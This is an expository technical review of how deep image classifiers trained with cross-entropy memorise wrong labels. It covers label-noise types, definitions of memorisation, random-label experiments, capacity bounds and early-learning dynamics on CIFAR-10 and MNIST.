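# Memorisation of wrong labels in deep networks trained with cross-entropy, and its cost to generalisation

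## Mislabelled data, cross-entropy and what counts as memorisation

Deep neural networks that sort images into classes learn from labelled examples, and in most large collections some of the labels are wrong. Large networks can fit the wrong labels along with the right ones, and can even fit a training set in which every label is random. When trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, they usually fit the correct labels first, in a phase that researchers call early learning. They then fit the wrong labels, which is called memorisation, and their accuracy on new data often falls as they do so. A common remedy is early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted all its training labels. The drop in accuracy varies a good deal. In some settings a network fits every wrong label and still predicts nearly as well as possible on new data, which theorists call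 benign overfitting.

### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and picks one class from a fixed list. A neural network does this with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. For each input it computes a raw score for every class, the logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With c classes and logits z_1 to z_c, the probability of class y is

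p_y = exp(z_y) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_c)).

The cross-entropy loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label supplied. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, split it into two parts:

loss = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_c)).

Only the first part of the loss depends on the label, and no part depends on the true class. If the label is wrong, the loss approaches zero as the network's probability for the wrong class approaches one.

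Suppose a network with three classes is given a photograph of a deer and outputs logits of 3 for "deer", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "truck". Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. If the label is "deer", the cross-entropy loss is 0.17. If an annotator has mislabelled the photograph "cat", the loss for the same output is 2.17, nearly thirteen times as large. To reduce that loss to 0.17, the network would have to give "cat" a probability of 84 per cent, the same probability it now gives the correct class.

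Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. Each step uses a small batch of examples to compute the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch, and a run typically lasts a hundred epochs or more. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the update rule for mislabelled data as the ordinary rule with the supplied label in place of the true one, so the rule does not distinguish wrong labels from correct ones.

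A network can have a low training loss and still do badly on new inputs, so researchers keep back a separate test set. Clean test accuracy is the share of these unseen examples on which the network's output matches the true class. The gap between training and test accuracy can be large because modern networks are usually over-parameterised, meaning they have more trainable parameters than training examples. For example, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used a training set of 50,000 images in 100 classes. For that task, the last layer alone of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has more than 200,000 parameters. A network interpolates the data when it fits every training label, including the wrong ones.

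Most of the experiments on wrong labels use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat and truck. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The related CIFAR-100 has the same numbers of images spread over 100 classes. Song and colleagues put the share of wrong labels in both sets at roughly zero. Experimenters can therefore corrupt some of the labels themselves, record which ones they changed, and score the network separately on the correct and the wrong labels.

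### Where wrong labels come from, and how common they are

Labelling data is expensive, and cheaper methods produce errors. Crowd workers make mistakes, search engines return pictures that do not match the query, and the text around an image on a web page may describe something else. Even experts disagree on hard cases, and an attacker can flip labels. Song and colleagues report that between 8.0 and 38.5 per cent of labels are wrong in real datasets. This range comes from four collections of web images whose makers did not all measure errors in the same way.

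The upper figure comes from Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*. They collected over a million clothing pictures from online shops and gave an image one of 14 labels if the seller's text contained keywords for only that label. They then corrected a portion of the labels by hand and found that 61.54 per cent of the originals were right, so 38.46 per cent were wrong. The collection, Clothing1M, is now a standard benchmark.

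The lower figure is for ANIMAL-10N, which has 50,000 training images of ten easily confused animals, labelled by human annotators. In *SELFIE*, Song, Kim and Lee (2019) estimated its noise rate (the fraction of training labels that are wrong) at 8 per cent. They used cross-validation, training networks on part of the data and scoring them on the rest, so the estimate is inferred from the behaviour of trained networks.

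Two sets fall between these, at about 20 per cent. One is Food-101N, which has 310,000 food pictures from the web. Lee, He and colleagues (2017), in *CleanNet*, estimated that 80 per cent of its labels were right. The survey by Song and colleagues lists 18.4 per cent as wrong, while *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* gives 20. The other set is WebVision, which has 2.4 million images from Google and Flickr searches. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *WebVision Database*, asked three crowd workers to check the label on each of 200,000 of these images. No worker accepted the label for about 20 per cent of them, but a majority accepted it for only 66 per cent, so the noise rate could be put at 34 per cent by a stricter standard. The rate also varied greatly between classes. Workers accepted 199 of 200 images labelled as tractors and 24 of 200 labelled as cigarette lighters.

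So the range describes a few datasets that were deliberately made cheaply, and is a poor guide to labelled data in general. Error rates can also exceed it. CIFAR-10N, in which crowd workers relabelled the CIFAR-10 images, comes in versions with about 9, 18 and 40 per cent of labels wrong. At the other end, curated benchmarks have errors too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3 per cent of labels are wrong on average across ten popular test sets, based on likely errors that an algorithm flagged and people then checked. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick worked with expert ecologists to examine the 13,450 wild-animal pictures in ImageNet's validation set and found 12 per cent wrongly labelled.

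### Three kinds of label noise

Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over the other classes, whatever the image looks like. At a noise rate of τ, a true label is kept with probability 1 − τ and changed to each of the c − 1 wrong classes with probability τ/(c − 1). With ten classes and a noise rate of 20 per cent, an image of a deer has a 2.2 per cent chance of being labelled a truck and the same chance of being labelled a horse. Hardly any real annotators make errors like this, but researchers use symmetric noise as a baseline because it is simple and because the choice of wrong label is random.

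Class-dependent noise, or asymmetric noise, makes some label errors more likely than others. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) follow the usual recipe for CIFAR-10 in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*. It relabels trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swaps cats with dogs. The other five classes keep their labels. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) uses a newer variant that first trains a reference network, then directs more of the errors to the classes that network confuses.

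With example-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the individual image as well as its class. Xiao and colleagues saw this in their clothing data, where the hoodies that sellers had listed as windbreakers or jackets tended to look alike. Song and colleagues cite a later statistical test showing that errors in the same data almost certainly depend on the image. Example-dependent noise is the most realistic kind and the hardest to model, and much of the theory omits it.

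The kind of noise affects what a network can learn from the errors. Symmetric noise has no pattern, so a network can fit a wrong label only by treating that image as a special case. But if annotators label 40 per cent of deer as "horse", the errors follow a pattern, and a network that tends towards "horse" for deer has partly learned how the annotators mislabel them.

### Two ways of counting the noise

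The term "20 per cent symmetric noise" has two meanings in the literature. Some experimenters, including Wang and colleagues, pick 20 per cent of the examples and move each to a different class, so that 20 per cent of the labels are wrong. Others, as in *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023), pick 20 per cent and redraw each label at random from all the classes, including the correct one, so some of the redrawn labels are correct by chance. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls the first convention "symm-exc" because the draw excludes the true label, and the second "symm-inc" because the draw includes it.

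Lemire Paquin and colleagues give the noise rate as p(c − 1)/c when each label has probability p of being redrawn uniformly from c classes. Redrawing 20 per cent of CIFAR-10's training labels produces 10,000 new labels, of which about 1,000 match the true class, so the noise rate is 18 per cent.

| Share of labels redrawn | Wrong, 2 classes | Wrong, 10 classes | Wrong, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
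| 20% | 10% | 18% | 19.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% | 49.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% | 99% |

The discrepancy is small with many classes but serious with two. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran, 2022) defines its noise level as the fraction of labels redrawn and proves its theorems for two classes, where a level of 50 per cent leaves three quarters of the labels correct. The bottom row also shows the noise rate at which symmetric noise destroys all information. With ten classes this rate is 90 per cent, which makes every class equally likely to appear as the label of any image.

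With class-dependent noise, the flip probability can be higher than the share of training labels that are wrong. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* applies the CIFAR-10 recipe with a flip probability of 40 per cent, but the recipe flips labels in only five of the ten classes, so 20 per cent of all training labels are wrong.

### What counts as memorisation

In research on label noise, memorisation means fitting a training example's wrong label, which the network could not predict from the rest of the data. Forouzesh and colleagues measure it with the memorisation ratio, the fraction of wrongly labelled training examples for which the network outputs the wrong label it was given. If 10,000 training images carry wrong labels and the network reproduces 9,000 of them, the ratio is 90 per cent.

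They also tracked the memorisation of a single picture, using two copies of GoogLeNet, an image network. One copy had trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels and reached a test accuracy of 95.36 per cent. The other had trained with a 50 per cent noise level and reached 58.35 per cent. Each then trained on one picture of a deer labelled "cat". The first copy needed 99 steps to memorise the label, and the second needed two. One picture is weak evidence, but the result illustrates that memorisation depends on how long training continues and what the network has already learned.

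Other researchers use the word differently. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list seven definitions in *Memorization in deep learning*. They find that none is widely used, and complain that many papers treat "memorisation" as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting". Some of the seven definitions concern privacy, for instance whether an outsider can extract a rare string of text from a language model.

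The most influential rival comes from Feldman, and Feldman and Zhang put it to the test. It compares training with an example and training without it. For a training set S and an example i with input x_i and label y_i,

mem(i) = Pr[output on x_i is y_i, after training on S] − Pr[output on x_i is y_i, after training on S without i].

The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the initial parameter values. An ordinary image of a deer labelled "deer" scores near 0, because the network would learn to classify it correctly from the other deer images. A deer labelled "cat" scores near 1 if the network fits it, because hardly any network would predict "cat" without training on that label. But a correctly labelled deer in a strange pose can also score high if no other training image resembles it.

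Feldman and Zhang estimated this by training 4,000 networks on random 70 per cent portions of CIFAR-100 and comparing, for each image, the networks trained on it with those that were not. Leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs. They found 18,099 training images with a score above 0.25, about 36 per cent of the set. As nearly all CIFAR-100 labels are correct, most of these images must have been correctly labelled.

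They also found that such memorisation helps. On ImageNet, about 32 per cent of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, against 2.6 for removing the same number at random. In CIFAR-100, they removed training images that each strongly affected the prediction on some test image of the same class, then retrained. Accuracy on the affected test images dropped from 72 to 45 per cent, which accounted for almost the whole loss across the test set. Feldman's explanation is that natural data has a long tail of rare cases, and that a learning algorithm often cannot distinguish a rare but correct example from a mislabelled one. An algorithm that fits the rare examples will therefore also fit the mislabelled ones.

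For symmetric noise, the two definitions give nearly the same results on mislabelled examples, because a network trained without a particular random label will seldom predict it. The results differ when the errors have a pattern. If most deer in a training set are labelled "horse", a network will probably call a new deer a horse too. The memorisation ratio counts each mislabelled training deer as memorised, but the leave-one-out score stays close to zero because the network would have given the same answer without that example.

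## Why large networks can fit labels that carry no information

Feldman's account gives a reason for fitting unusual examples, but it assumes that the network can fit them. Training a network on labels unrelated to the images tests this ability directly, because any training accuracy well above chance must then come from memorisation.

### The randomisation tests

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several standard image networks on CIFAR-10 after redrawing every training label at random from all ten classes, which made about 90 per cent of them wrong. They kept the new labels fixed throughout training and used the same training settings as for the true labels. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network (one that scans the image with small filters), reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images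 and 9.78 per cent on the test images, where random guessing gives 10 per cent.

Other networks did almost the same. The figures below come from runs without weight decay or data augmentation, two common safeguards against overfitting.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
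| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues had not tuned any settings for the task and thought that tuning might have let the network fit the rest.

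Training on random labels was also surprisingly easy. The loss took longer to start falling than with true labels but then fell quickly, and training took longer overall by only a small constant factor. When the experimenters randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label, but test error rose steadily with the share randomised.

Zhang and colleagues also applied one fixed shuffle of the pixels to every image, then a different shuffle to each image, and then replaced the images with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The networks fitted all of these too. With separately shuffled pixels or Gaussian noise, the loss began to fall sooner than with random labels on real photographs. They suggest that this is because noise images lie far apart, while two photographs of deer are similar and the network has to separate them if their random labels differ.

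### Why the standard guarantees become empty

One explanation for why networks do well on new data was that they could produce only a limited range of functions. Rademacher complexity measures this range by how well the functions can match coin flips. Take n inputs x_1 to x_n, give each a label σ_i of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and let H be the set of functions available, each with outputs of +1 or −1. Then

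Rad(H) = average over coin tosses of [ the largest value, over h in H, of (σ_1 h(x_1) + … + σ_n h(x_n)) / n ].

If some function in H matches every set of coin flips, the complexity is 1. If no function does much better than chance, it is close to 0. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the textbook guarantee for two classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

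true error ≤ training error + Rad(H) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.018. A network with zero training error and a complexity of 0.05 would then be wrong on at most 7 per cent of new examples. But a network that can fit random labels has a complexity near 1, which raises the limit to 102 per cent, and any network meets that. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the formula is for two, but Zhang and colleagues say the same results hold for related two-class problems. The VC dimension, an older measure, gives no useful limit for a similar reason, because it counts how many points the functions can label in every possible way.

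The random-label result shows that gradient descent can reach more than a few simple functions out of the huge range an architecture can represent. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If training could reach only a small set of functions, training error would be a good guide to true error. True error on random labels is bound to be high, so training error would also be high, but in fact it is close to zero.

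Their argument also applies to ordinary mislabelled data. Suppose the best possible classifier disagrees with a fraction q of the labels because those labels are wrong. A network that fits every training label has zero training error, but its error on new examples with equally noisy labels is at least q. If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, the gap between training and test error is at least 20 percentage points, however large the training set. This is consistent with the classical theorems, which guarantee good results for every possible data distribution if the range of functions the network can represent is small. A network with a huge range can still do well on natural images without that guarantee.

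Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that other long-established bounds do work. They depend on the particular function that training found, and the number of alternatives does not matter. Choose a weighting P over functions before looking at the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

If P favours functions that compress to small files, a huge network can have a useful guarantee as long as it compresses well after training. Wilson cites a bound of this type that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6 per cent.

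The same formula correctly gives no guarantee for random labels. Fifty thousand random choices among ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a function that reproduces them all needs a description of about that length. For a description that long, the formula gives an error limit of 107 per cent. Compressibility therefore distinguishes a network that has learned a pattern from one that has memorised noise, which Rademacher complexity cannot do.

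Wilson also points out that a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, can fit altered CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still predict reasonably well, so the behaviour is not unique to neural networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues are wary of explanations based on the simplicity of a single function, because the length of a function's description depends on the code used to write it. Both sides accept that the networks can fit random labels but disagree about what explains good predictions on natural data, which is also the subject of theories of harmless interpolation.

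### A two-layer network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a very simple network can fit any labels. It has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For n training examples, each made up of d numbers, the network computes

c(x) = w_1 max(a·x − b_1, 0) + … + w_n max(a·x − b_n, 0).

The network has 2n + d parameters, made up of the d entries of the direction a, n thresholds b and n output weights w. For any n distinct inputs and any target values y_1 to y_n, some choice of these parameters makes the network output each input's target exactly.

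1. Choose a direction a along which all the inputs have different projections a·x. Almost any direction works, because the inputs are distinct. Number the inputs in order of their projections, t_1 < t_2 < … < t_n.
2. Put one threshold just below each projection, so that b_1 < t_1 < b_2 < t_2 < … < b_n < t_n. Unit j then outputs zero for every input before the j-th and a positive number from the j-th onwards.
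3. Set the output weights in order. Only unit 1 is active on the first input, so w_1 = y_1/(t_1 − b_1). Units 1 and 2 are active on the second input, and w_1 is already fixed, so w_2 supplies whatever is missing. Continue to the last input. Each step divides by t_i − b_i, which is never zero, so a solution always exists.

Take three inputs with projections 1, 2 and 3, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and labels +1, −1 and +1. The equations are

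0.5 w_1 = 1, so w_1 = 2;

1.5 w_1 + 0.5 w_2 = −1, so w_2 = −8;

2.5 w_1 + 1.5 w_2 + 0.5 w_3 = 1, so w_3 = 16.

The weights grow because each unit stays active beyond its own input, so the next unit has to cancel that output as well as produce a new label. Between the inputs the output overshoots, rising to 2 at 1.5 and falling to −4 at 2.5. If the labels keep alternating, the next two weights are −24 and 32. If every label were +1, the first three weights would be 2, −4 and 4, and later ones would stay at 4 in size. Closer inputs also need larger weights, ten times as large if all the gaps shrink to a tenth. In this construction, the network therefore needs large weights to give neighbouring inputs different labels, as it often must to fit random label noise.

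A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the construction needs 103,072 parameters to fit any labelling of the training set. The small Inception network has sixteen times as many.

Later constructions need far fewer parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that about √n parameters are enough to memorise n inputs, up to logarithmic factors, if the inputs are reasonably well separated. However, each weight must then hold many digits. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, extended this to networks of adjustable width W and depth L. If the inputs are at least δ apart and there are C classes, their networks need W²L² log W to be of the order of n(log(1/δ) + log C). They also cite a proof that the number of parameters must grow in proportion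 to n when inputs can be extremely close together, even with only two classes.

### How many random labels trained networks fit

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how much data a network can fit through training. They trained fresh copies of the network on larger and larger samples until it could no longer fit every label. They also checked that each run had reached a minimum of the loss, to rule out failures caused by stopping too soon.

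The networks fitted far fewer randomly labelled images than they had parameters, and the number of images they fitted grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. Convolutional networks fitted more than fully connected ones of the same size. With correct labels, convolutional networks could fit more images than they had parameters, because one pattern covers many images. The more a network's capacity for correct labels exceeded its capacity for random ones, the smaller the gap between its training and test accuracy (correlation −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones).

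An over-parameterised network is not certain to fit wrong labels, but the CIFAR-10 networks that Zhang and colleagues tested had ample capacity to do so, with 24 to 35 parameters per training image.

### Weight decay, augmentation and dropout

Practitioners use regularisers to discourage overfitting. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the images, such as cropped or flipped ones. Dropout sets a random share of the units to zero at each step, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them.

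Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay, data augmentation and dropout rarely stopped a network from fitting random labels. On CIFAR-10 with weight decay at its usual strength, Inception and the deeper fully connected network still fitted all the labels, the shallower one fitted 99.21 per cent, and only AlexNet failed to converge. Inception fitted 99.93 per cent with random cropping and 99.28 per cent with flips and rotations, although both took more epochs. On ImageNet, the share of labels fitted fell from 95.20 per cent to 87.81 per cent with weight decay, and to 91.18 per cent with both weight decay and dropout.

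They also trained networks on the true labels with the regularisers switched off. Inception's test accuracy fell from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent on ImageNet. The 18-point loss on ImageNet is large, but random guessing would have scored only 0.1 per cent. They concluded that regularisers help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions on new data.

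Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, took a more favourable view of dropout. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones, and varied the strength of each regulariser over a wide range. For each setting, they compared training accuracy on random labels with accuracy on held-out images after training on true labels. Dropout could greatly reduce training accuracy on random labels with little effect on held-out accuracy, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds slightly altered images chosen to fool the network. Other regularisers, including weight decay, did this less well.

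The two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues mostly used default regularisation strengths and asked whether the networks could still fit the labels, while Arpit and colleagues looked for the strengths that hindered memorisation most. Arpit and colleagues describe the effect as a limit on the speed of memorisation, and a run of fixed length cannot show whether the network would eventually have fitted the labels. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, who trained to a minimum of the loss, found that weight decay reduced the number of labels a network could fit, as did label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the given label to slightly below 1.

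### Memorisation when the labels are correct

A network that can fit random labels might never use that ability in ordinary training. Becker and colleagues tested this by giving each image two labels, its true class and an arbitrary one. They trained the network on the true classes as usual and attached an extra output layer, a "random label prediction head", that learned to predict the arbitrary labels from the network's last internal layer. The arbitrary labels affected only the extra layer, so training did not push the rest of the network to store them.

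On ImageNet, the main network was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. With 100,000 possible arbitrary labels, the extra layer predicted about 70 per cent of them correctly, so the transformer's internal representation must have contained enough detail to tell many of the training images apart. The extra layer failed when attached to an untrained network, which shows that it could not predict the labels by itself. Accuracy was close to zero after the transformer's first block and high in the later ones. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, dropout, weight decay and label smoothing each lowered the extra layer's accuracy.

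The measure's result depends on the size of the extra layer, and on CIFAR-100 it hardly correlated with Feldman and Zhang's leave-one-out score (r = 0.08). A network can hold enough detail to identify an image without needing that detail to classify it.

Becker and colleagues then penalised the main network whenever the extra layer succeeded. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5 per cent on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100. The benefit disappeared when they trained on smaller portions of ImageNet, which fits Feldman's argument about rare cases. With 10 per cent label noise added to ImageNet, the penalty lowered training accuracy on the mislabelled images and had little effect on the others.

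### What networks do after memorising the same labels

A network that has memorised random labels still assigns a label to every new image. If it worked like a lookup table that returned the label of the most similar training image, and all networks measured similarity in the same way, separately trained networks would assign the same labels. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested this by training 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels, varying only the initial parameter values.

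The networks trained on random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, they grew more confident as training went on but also disagreed more. Networks trained on true labels disagreed little on either set. So random labels fix a network's outputs on the training images, while its outputs on other images depend largely on its starting point. The networks still had some tendencies in common, because they disagreed less than they would have if each had picked its answers independently.

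Attri and Guth also trained networks of eight widths on five portions of the data, from 3,125 to 50,000 images. The width needed to memorise random labels grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of images, so sixteen times as many images required about three times the width. The parameter count grows roughly as the square of the width, so it rose about ninefold. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found somewhat faster growth, in proportion to the number of images, but the ninefold estimate is rough. When the images were random pixels, the exponent was higher, at 0.5 to 0.7.

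### How fitting time depends on the amount of data

If a network stored each random label separately, the number of times it had to train on an image would not depend on how many other images there were. Attri and Guth found that it fell as the training set grew. For a fairly wide network, the number of epochs needed to reach 95 per cent training accuracy on n images followed

t95(n) = a + b/n,

with a = 34.7 for random labels and b between 72,000 and 78,000. This is also the number of presentations per image. The table takes b as 75,000 and adds the number of parameter updates, with 108 images in each batch.

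| Training images | Presentations per image | Updates per epoch | Total updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 34.7 + 24.0 = 58.7 | about 29 | about 1,700 |
| 50,000 | 34.7 + 1.5 = 36.2 | about 463 | about 16,800 |

The larger set needs fewer presentations of each image but ten times as many updates. Attri and Guth take the fall in presentations as a sign that unrelated examples help one another, but say they have not found the mechanism. A simpler possible explanation is that every run needs a similar warm-up. Converted into updates, the b term is about 700 whatever the size of the training set, and a small set takes more epochs to reach that number. The value of b was also nearly the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels, which fits this explanation.

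In a second series, Attri and Guth raised the batch size in proportion to the training set, which kept the number of updates per epoch constant. The number of presentations still fell for random labels. But they also raised the learning rate, so each update moved the parameters further, and the series does not rule out a warm-up. The evidence is thin because they ran each setting only once, and they offer the formula only as a summary of their measurements.

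Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite trend. In their experiments, the number of epochs needed to reach 100 per cent training accuracy rose with the size of the training set, and rose more steeply when more of the data was noise. They used fully connected networks with 4,096 units and created the noise by replacing images with Gaussian noise. Attri and Guth used convolutional networks, and their formula covers training only up to 95 per cent accuracy, which leaves out the examples that are hardest to fit. This cutoff probably matters little for random labels, since they saw the same fall in the time to reach 100 per cent.

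The type of noise and the training settings probably matter more. Attri and Guth's random-pixel test is the nearest match to Arpit and colleagues' noise, and its trend depended on the settings. With a fixed batch size, larger sets needed fewer presentations. When batch size and learning rate grew with the data, the network failed to memorise sets of 12,500 images or more within 100 epochs. Spare capacity may also matter, because adding examples must slow a network that is close to its capacity limit but need not slow one with plenty of room.

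The measured time to fit random labels can depend on how training accuracy is scored. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), fitting times for transformers trained on random labels with dropout were two to fourteen times shorter when training accuracy was measured after each epoch with dropout off than when it was measured during training with dropout on.

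## Correct labels are usually fitted before wrong ones

The random-label experiments show that networks can memorise labels, but random labels leave almost no pattern to learn. In real training sets most labels are usually correct, so a network has both a pattern to learn and errors to memorise. Tracking the correctly and wrongly labelled images separately during training shows when the network learns the pattern and when it memorises the errors.

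### One training run over time

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), Liu, Razavian and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy after flipping 40 per cent of the labels at random. They tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled training images separately. For each mislabelled image, they recorded whether the network output the true class, the wrong label or some third class.

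Early in training, the network learned to predict the true classes, even for many of the mislabelled images. Later it predicted the wrong labels for the mislabelled images instead. For example, it was likely to classify a deer labelled "cat" as a deer for a while, and as a cat by the end.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) measures this sequence in a smaller experiment on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Baygorrea and Gomes trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units for 200 epochs. They changed a set share of the labels, called the noise rate, to other digits, with each wrong digit equally likely. The figures are averages over ten runs.

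| Noise rate | Mislabelled images given their true class at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy (epoch) | Epoch when 10% memorised | Epoch when 50% memorised | Epoch when 90% memorised | Memorised by epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% (5.6) | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 97.9% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% (4.9) | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 98.0% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% (4.1) | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 97.4% |
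| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% (3.1) | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 96.2% |

In the runs with 40 per cent of labels wrong, the network gave 95.7 per cent of the mislabelled images their true class after five epochs, and at most 3 per cent their wrong label. Its training accuracy against the supplied labels was only 59.1 per cent, because it recognised nearly every digit and so its predictions matched the labels only where they were right. Clean test accuracy peaked at about the same time, about seven epochs before the network had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels. By epoch 200 it had memorised 98 per cent of them, and test accuracy had fallen from 96.5 to 65.9 per cent.

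The network sometimes moved from the true class to a third class before it fitted the wrong label. At a noise rate of 80 per cent, around epoch 16, it assigned 36 per cent of the mislabelled images to a class that was neither the true one nor the wrong label. That share fell to 3 per cent by the end of training.

The order holds for individual images as well as on average. Over the first ten epochs, a randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher loss than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one 99.9 per cent of the time at 40 per cent noise, and 97.7 per cent of the time at 80 per cent noise. When Baygorrea and Gomes averaged the loss over 50 epochs, the figure for 80 per cent noise dropped to 72.2 per cent, because by then the network had fitted many of the wrong labels.

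Fitting the last few labels took much longer. The runs in the table used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each parameter, with a constant learning rate. None reached 99.9 per cent training accuracy in 200 epochs. When Baygorrea and Gomes lowered Adam's learning rate gradually during training, the runs with noise rates of up to 60 per cent reached that accuracy. With ordinary gradient descent on small batches, every run with wrong labels reached it, typically after 113 to 122 epochs, compared with 18 epochs for the same network when every label was correct.

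### Peak accuracy and the learning rate

In 2017, Arpit and colleagues randomised between 20 and 80 per cent of the training labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy on held-out images. Held-out accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then declined as the network fitted the random labels. The peak was lower when more of the labels were random.

Lin and Bradic (2021), in *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins*, plotted the memorisation ratio during training. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images as cats or dogs, with 20 per cent of the labels in each class flipped. With only two classes, a mislabelled image counts as memorised whenever the network does not predict its true class, so random predictions would give a ratio of about 50 per cent. Early learning appears as a fall in the ratio.

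Lin and Bradic divide the 100 epochs into three phases:

- In epochs 1 to 20, test accuracy rose and the memorisation ratio fell to its lowest point.
- In epochs 20 to 40, test accuracy stopped improving. The ratio stayed near its minimum for about ten epochs and then began to rise.
- In epochs 40 to 100, the network memorised more and more of the wrong labels and test accuracy fell.

At epoch 75 their training schedule cut the learning rate to a tenth, and the ratio jumped. They do not explain why. Plausibly, a large step for one batch disturbs the fine adjustments that fit single images in other batches, while a small step leaves them mostly intact. Networks can memorise without such a cut, as they did in Baygorrea and Gomes's main runs, where the learning rate was constant. But a cut can change when memorisation starts, so the epoch at which it starts under one training schedule is a poor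 guide to another.

### Why networks learn shared patterns first

Arpit and colleagues tested whether some examples are easier to learn than others. They trained a fully connected network for one epoch, repeated this 100 times with new initial weights and a new order of examples, and counted how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run.

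Arpit and colleagues then replaced the images with random noise. If the network had the same 10 per cent chance of classifying each noise image correctly, most images would be classified correctly in 4 to 16 of 100 runs. The observed variation matched this spread, so no noise image was easier than any other. With real images and random labels, examples differed in difficulty less than they did with the original labels, but more than chance would predict. Presumably some groups of similar images had received the same random label unusually often, which gave the network a weak pattern to use.

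Correct labels are usually fitted first because examples with a shared pattern change the weights in similar directions. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of deer. At a symmetric noise rate of 40 per cent, 3,000 of them keep the label "deer" and the remaining 2,000 are spread over the other nine classes, about 222 in each. At the start of training, the network's errors are of similar size on all these images, so the largest group has the largest effect. The 3,000 images labelled "deer" change the weights so that features common to deer raise the logit for "deer", while only about 222 do the same for "cat". The network soon outputs "deer" for most images with those features, including the mislabelled ones.

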